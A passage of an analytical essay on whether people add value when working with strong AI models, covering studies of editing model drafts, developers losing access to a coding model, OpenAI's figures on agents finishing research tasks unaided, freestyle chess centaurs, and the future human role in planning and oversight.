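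Merali estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's own grade by 0.51 points. At that rate, it takes about 1.7 such increases to get from 3.5, where people added a good deal, to 4.35, where they added nothing. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so the synergy would last roughly two years, or less with better algorithms.

### Did people make good drafts worse?

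Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the strongest models' output. The averages show only that participants handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone, and editing may not be the reason. Participants rated their use of the model at 3.6 out of 5, so some may hardly have used it. If a third had handed in the model's answer unchanged and scored 6, and the rest had worked alone and scored 3.52, the average would also be about 4.35. This can't be the full explanation, because people with weak models did better than either the people or the models did alone, so many must have combined the model's work with their own. But the strongest models may have helped less than they could have mainly because people didn't use them, and a firm would need a different remedy for that than for bad editing.

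The bonus may have affected how hard people tried. It paid nothing extra for a 6 or a 7, so it gave people no reason to improve an answer they thought worth 5. But the average was below 5, so many people missed the bonus. Pasting in a strong model's answer would probably have earned it, and would also have been a quick way to finish. Most people evidently didn't do this, either because they couldn't tell how good the answer was or because they felt they had to contribute something.

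Participants may also have had a reason to make the text look like their own. Merali did not pay for submissions graded 0 or 1, which typically showed a failure to follow instructions or "evidence of bot usage". That phrase may refer only to automated accounts, but if participants knew of the rule, some could have taken it as a warning against submitting text written by a model.

Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants and required at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, but applicants reported both themselves. More senior professionals might recognise a strong draft more reliably and have more to add to it, but physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the 2024 diagnosis trial, which is a reason not to assume so.

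The tasks probably favoured the model alone because they were short and the instructions contained everything needed to answer them. In a longer project, a person can contribute what she learned in last month's meeting, and a model without that information would score lower. Participants could also only chat with the model. An agent that returns a finished file leaves the person less to assemble and so fewer chances to make it worse, although she still has to decide whether to accept it. Merali's results are good evidence that people often fail to benefit from a model much better than they are, in line with the average loss in the two large reviews. The exact ceiling of 4.35 is probably specific to this pay scheme and these participants.

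### Nineteen days without the strongest model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off every customer until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption to study developers who lost the model for reasons unrelated to their work. Most went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks.

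Hua compared 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one public pull request during its first three days with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Among the Fable 5 users, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than while it was suspended, after adjusting for changes in the comparison group. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

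Developers with access to Fable 5 did not always use it. The share of these developers' pull requests that named the model fell from 82% to under 1% during the suspension and recovered only to 27% afterwards, when Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it for the first week. Hua estimates the effect on a pull request that used Fable 5 at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The results were much the same for the ordinary upgrades in 2026. For five of them, Hua compared 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before they switched to the newer model with those in the week after. The merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%).

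The merge rate is a poor test of a better model, however. Hua checked 2,019 of the pull requests and found that 95% of the merged ones had been merged by the developer who opened them, and that 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows only that the developer was satisfied. The rate also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by at most 5.5 points.

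Developers also usually open a pull request only once the code seems good enough to keep. Suppose an older model needs three attempts at a bug fix and a newer one needs one. Both end in one merged pull request, and the merge rate doesn't include the older model's two failed attempts. Developers in the SWE-chat data discarded much of the code that agents wrote, so a better model could save a lot of work before a pull request is opened, which is when Hua starts counting.

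Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share did not rise after the upgrades. Automated tests did not fail less often either. These results make a large improvement in the code unlikely, but the weekly counts are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in output. If Merali is right that tasks take 8% less time each year, people get about 9% faster annually (1 ÷ 0.92). Anthropic upgraded its Opus models five times between February and September 2026, so each upgrade might bring a gain of one or two per cent, far too small for Hua to detect.

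The records also cover an unusual subset of work, because the study depends on pull requests that name the model in their description, and only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code do. Hua refitted the suspension estimate on all of the developers' pull requests and got a similar result, but Fable 5 had contributed to very few of them.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models could already do. The length of the descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features barely changed after an upgrade, which suggests that people did not start asking for harder things, though a week is a short time to change what they delegate. If Hua is right, a better model adds little until its user thinks of something harder to ask for.

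### Longer tasks without help

Researchers at OpenAI appear to be delegating more difficult work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish the company's research tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

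| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing the longer tasks more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March. But success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the remaining jobs, a researcher had to step in or the agent failed.

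OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents can do. Some of the rise could also come from running more agents or more expensive ones. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September.

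In OpenAI's September report of the same name, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but agents could still have made many of the decisions, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a program takes thousands of lines.

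Agents had also taken over some of the help colleagues used to give each other. Teams at OpenAI that held office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

In the November report's survey, the median researcher would rather have given up 40% of the team's headcount than lose frontier coding agents. Taken literally, six people with agents would be worth at least ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, and METR's respondents gave similarly generous answers about their own salaries. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

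OpenAI's estimates cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that left more of the planning to the agents. The organisers asked researchers with two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of model use to answer them. The researchers read the agents' papers and rejected both unambiguously. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, and newer agents may well do better. But the test suggests that success on defined tasks of a few hours doesn't carry over directly to projects where the agent has to notice that an idea is failing and look for another.

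### What happened in chess

Chess players have been through a complete cycle of this kind. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5. Kasparov then proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a program during the game, and in June 1998 he drew the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain.

From 2005, online "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter with any combination of players and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament in the best-known series, ahead of grandmasters who also used programs. Their expertise in using chess software seems to have mattered more than their strength as players. Players called such human–computer teams centaurs, the name researchers later gave to consultants who divide their work with a model. Also in 2005, in a match that lasted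 many months, the German correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer. Programs could still win, as an entry based on Hydra did in the second tournament of the series.

The teams' advantage then faded. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, and nobody has staged a major match between a champion and a machine since. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for a team over a program alone. At a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program finished first and the best human–computer team came third. Kasparov maintained that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the top machines. One tournament can't prove him wrong, but the lead that teams held in 2005 had at least become too small to see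 clearly. Teams therefore kept an edge for at least eight years after a machine first beat the champion in a match, and probably for less than twenty.

The freestyle teams never fell far behind programs playing alone. A player can always make the move the program recommends, so a team should do worse than its program only when the player wrongly overrules it or manages the clock badly. An analyst can likewise always submit the model's draft unchanged, but Merali's participants did far worse than the strongest models. Freestyle players knew their programs well and found out after every game whether their choices had worked. Merali's participants used a model for one short session after a single practice attempt, and had little chance to learn when it was better than they were.

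### How far office work resembles chess

Chess is probably a good guide to the parts of office work that have a clear answer and complete information. An analyst checking a figure against a filing, or a programmer fixing a bug until the tests pass, contributes mainly by catching errors. The checking formula applies here, so the person adds less as the model improves.

The goal of a chess game is always clear, but the goal of a piece of knowledge work may not be. A client who asks for "something on these three companies" may want reassurance, a reason to sell or a document for the board, and the analyst may have to find out which before anyone can judge a draft. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks with shortened instructions for a similar reason. A chess program also has the entire position, while a model writing the brief can't take account of the client's finance director distrusting one of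 the companies unless somebody has written it down where the model can read it.

People may not always have an advantage in knowing the background to a task or asking the client about it. A firm can let an agent read its emails and meeting notes, and the agent can ask the client what the brief is for. Current agents seldom stop to ask, but a better one might do it well. The person's only remaining advantage of this kind would then be information that nobody has recorded and that the client would share only with them.

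Knowledge work also differs from chess in responsibility, since a mistake in a legal brief can cost a client money and lead to a lawsuit, rather than just lose a game. A better model makes such errors rarer, but it still can't be sued or lose a licence.

Cheaper analysis also changes which office work is worth doing. In chess, the rules stayed the same as programs improved, so players had no new kind of move to make. But an analyst who gets a brief in ten minutes can take on questions that no one would have paid to answer before. People may therefore still contribute to office work as a whole even if they add nothing to any task that existed when the model arrived.

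### Moving up to planning and judgement

Many people expect professionals to stop carrying out the work but keep deciding what to do and whether the result is good enough. Present practice supports this view better than any other. In Anthropic's records, people made most of the planning decisions, and users with a working grasp of the subject got better results. Researchers at OpenAI set the priorities while agents wrote code and monitored experiments. The economic argument about the slowest step also supports this view. If Hua's developers gained little from a better model because they kept giving it familiar tasks, then they lacked someone who could think of a harder task worth doing.

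Hardly anyone has measured whether people plan better than current models, and neither Anthropic's records nor the Procter & Gamble experiment tested it. There is little direct evidence that agents still fail at open-ended work, and the two rejected papers are part of it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Firms may also need fewer people for planning than they did for execution. If one analyst can direct agents that do the work of five colleagues, she keeps her job, but her colleagues keep theirs only if clients want several times as many briefs. A firm with no juniors would also find it hard to replace her.

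### A role that ends

Someone who thinks the human role is temporary can accept all the evidence on planning and still treat it as a description of current models. People improve a model's work by correcting its mistakes or supplying what it lacks, and both contributions shrink as models get better and can read more of a firm's records. Merali's participants improved the output of weak models but fell far short of strong ones, and the models tested spanned only a few years. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, a large benefit measured today does not guarantee one later. Models' unaided success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Anyone who says that planning is different in kind has to explain why automation will stop there when it did not stop at routine work.

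The same evidence gives reasons to doubt that the human contribution will soon end in every kind of work. Agents at OpenAI did well at monitoring and badly at writing code for running models, though both are technical jobs in one company. When work has no clear test of success, a model has less to learn from and a firm has less reason to trust it unsupervised. If clients respond to cheap briefs by asking new questions, models have to master a growing set of tasks. Comparative advantage might also keep people employed, though on other work.

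The human role could therefore end task by task over many years, with no single end date. A firm that reviews its use of people only once a decade would miss this.

### Reasons that do not depend on performance

People may keep a role because others want them to have it, however capable models become. Legal liability, licensing rules and a client's wish to question the analyst who recommended a sale do not depend on the person doing the task better than a model, so a better model does not remove them. Phones can now beat the strongest chess players, but people still play in and watch tournaments.

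Human control of powerful systems is another reason to keep people involved. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and says that whether to go further must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Its support for keeping people in charge carries some weight because it has a strong commercial interest in automating research. However, it has made no promise about how many people that would take.

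This kind of supervision could become a formality. Engineers at Anthropic already can't read everything their agents write. A person who signs work she has no time to understand takes the blame for it without controlling it, and her signature doesn't give the client the responsible person they wanted. Firms that want accountability will have to make sure people have enough time and knowledge to refuse work, which costs more as agents produce more.

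Requiring people to rewrite the model's work may also lower quality. If Merali's gap carried over to an office, a firm that required analysts to rewrite a strong model's briefs would give up well over a point out of seven in quality to keep them involved. An analyst who could approve a brief or send it back with a reason, but not rewrite it, would keep the responsibility and probably reduce quality less.
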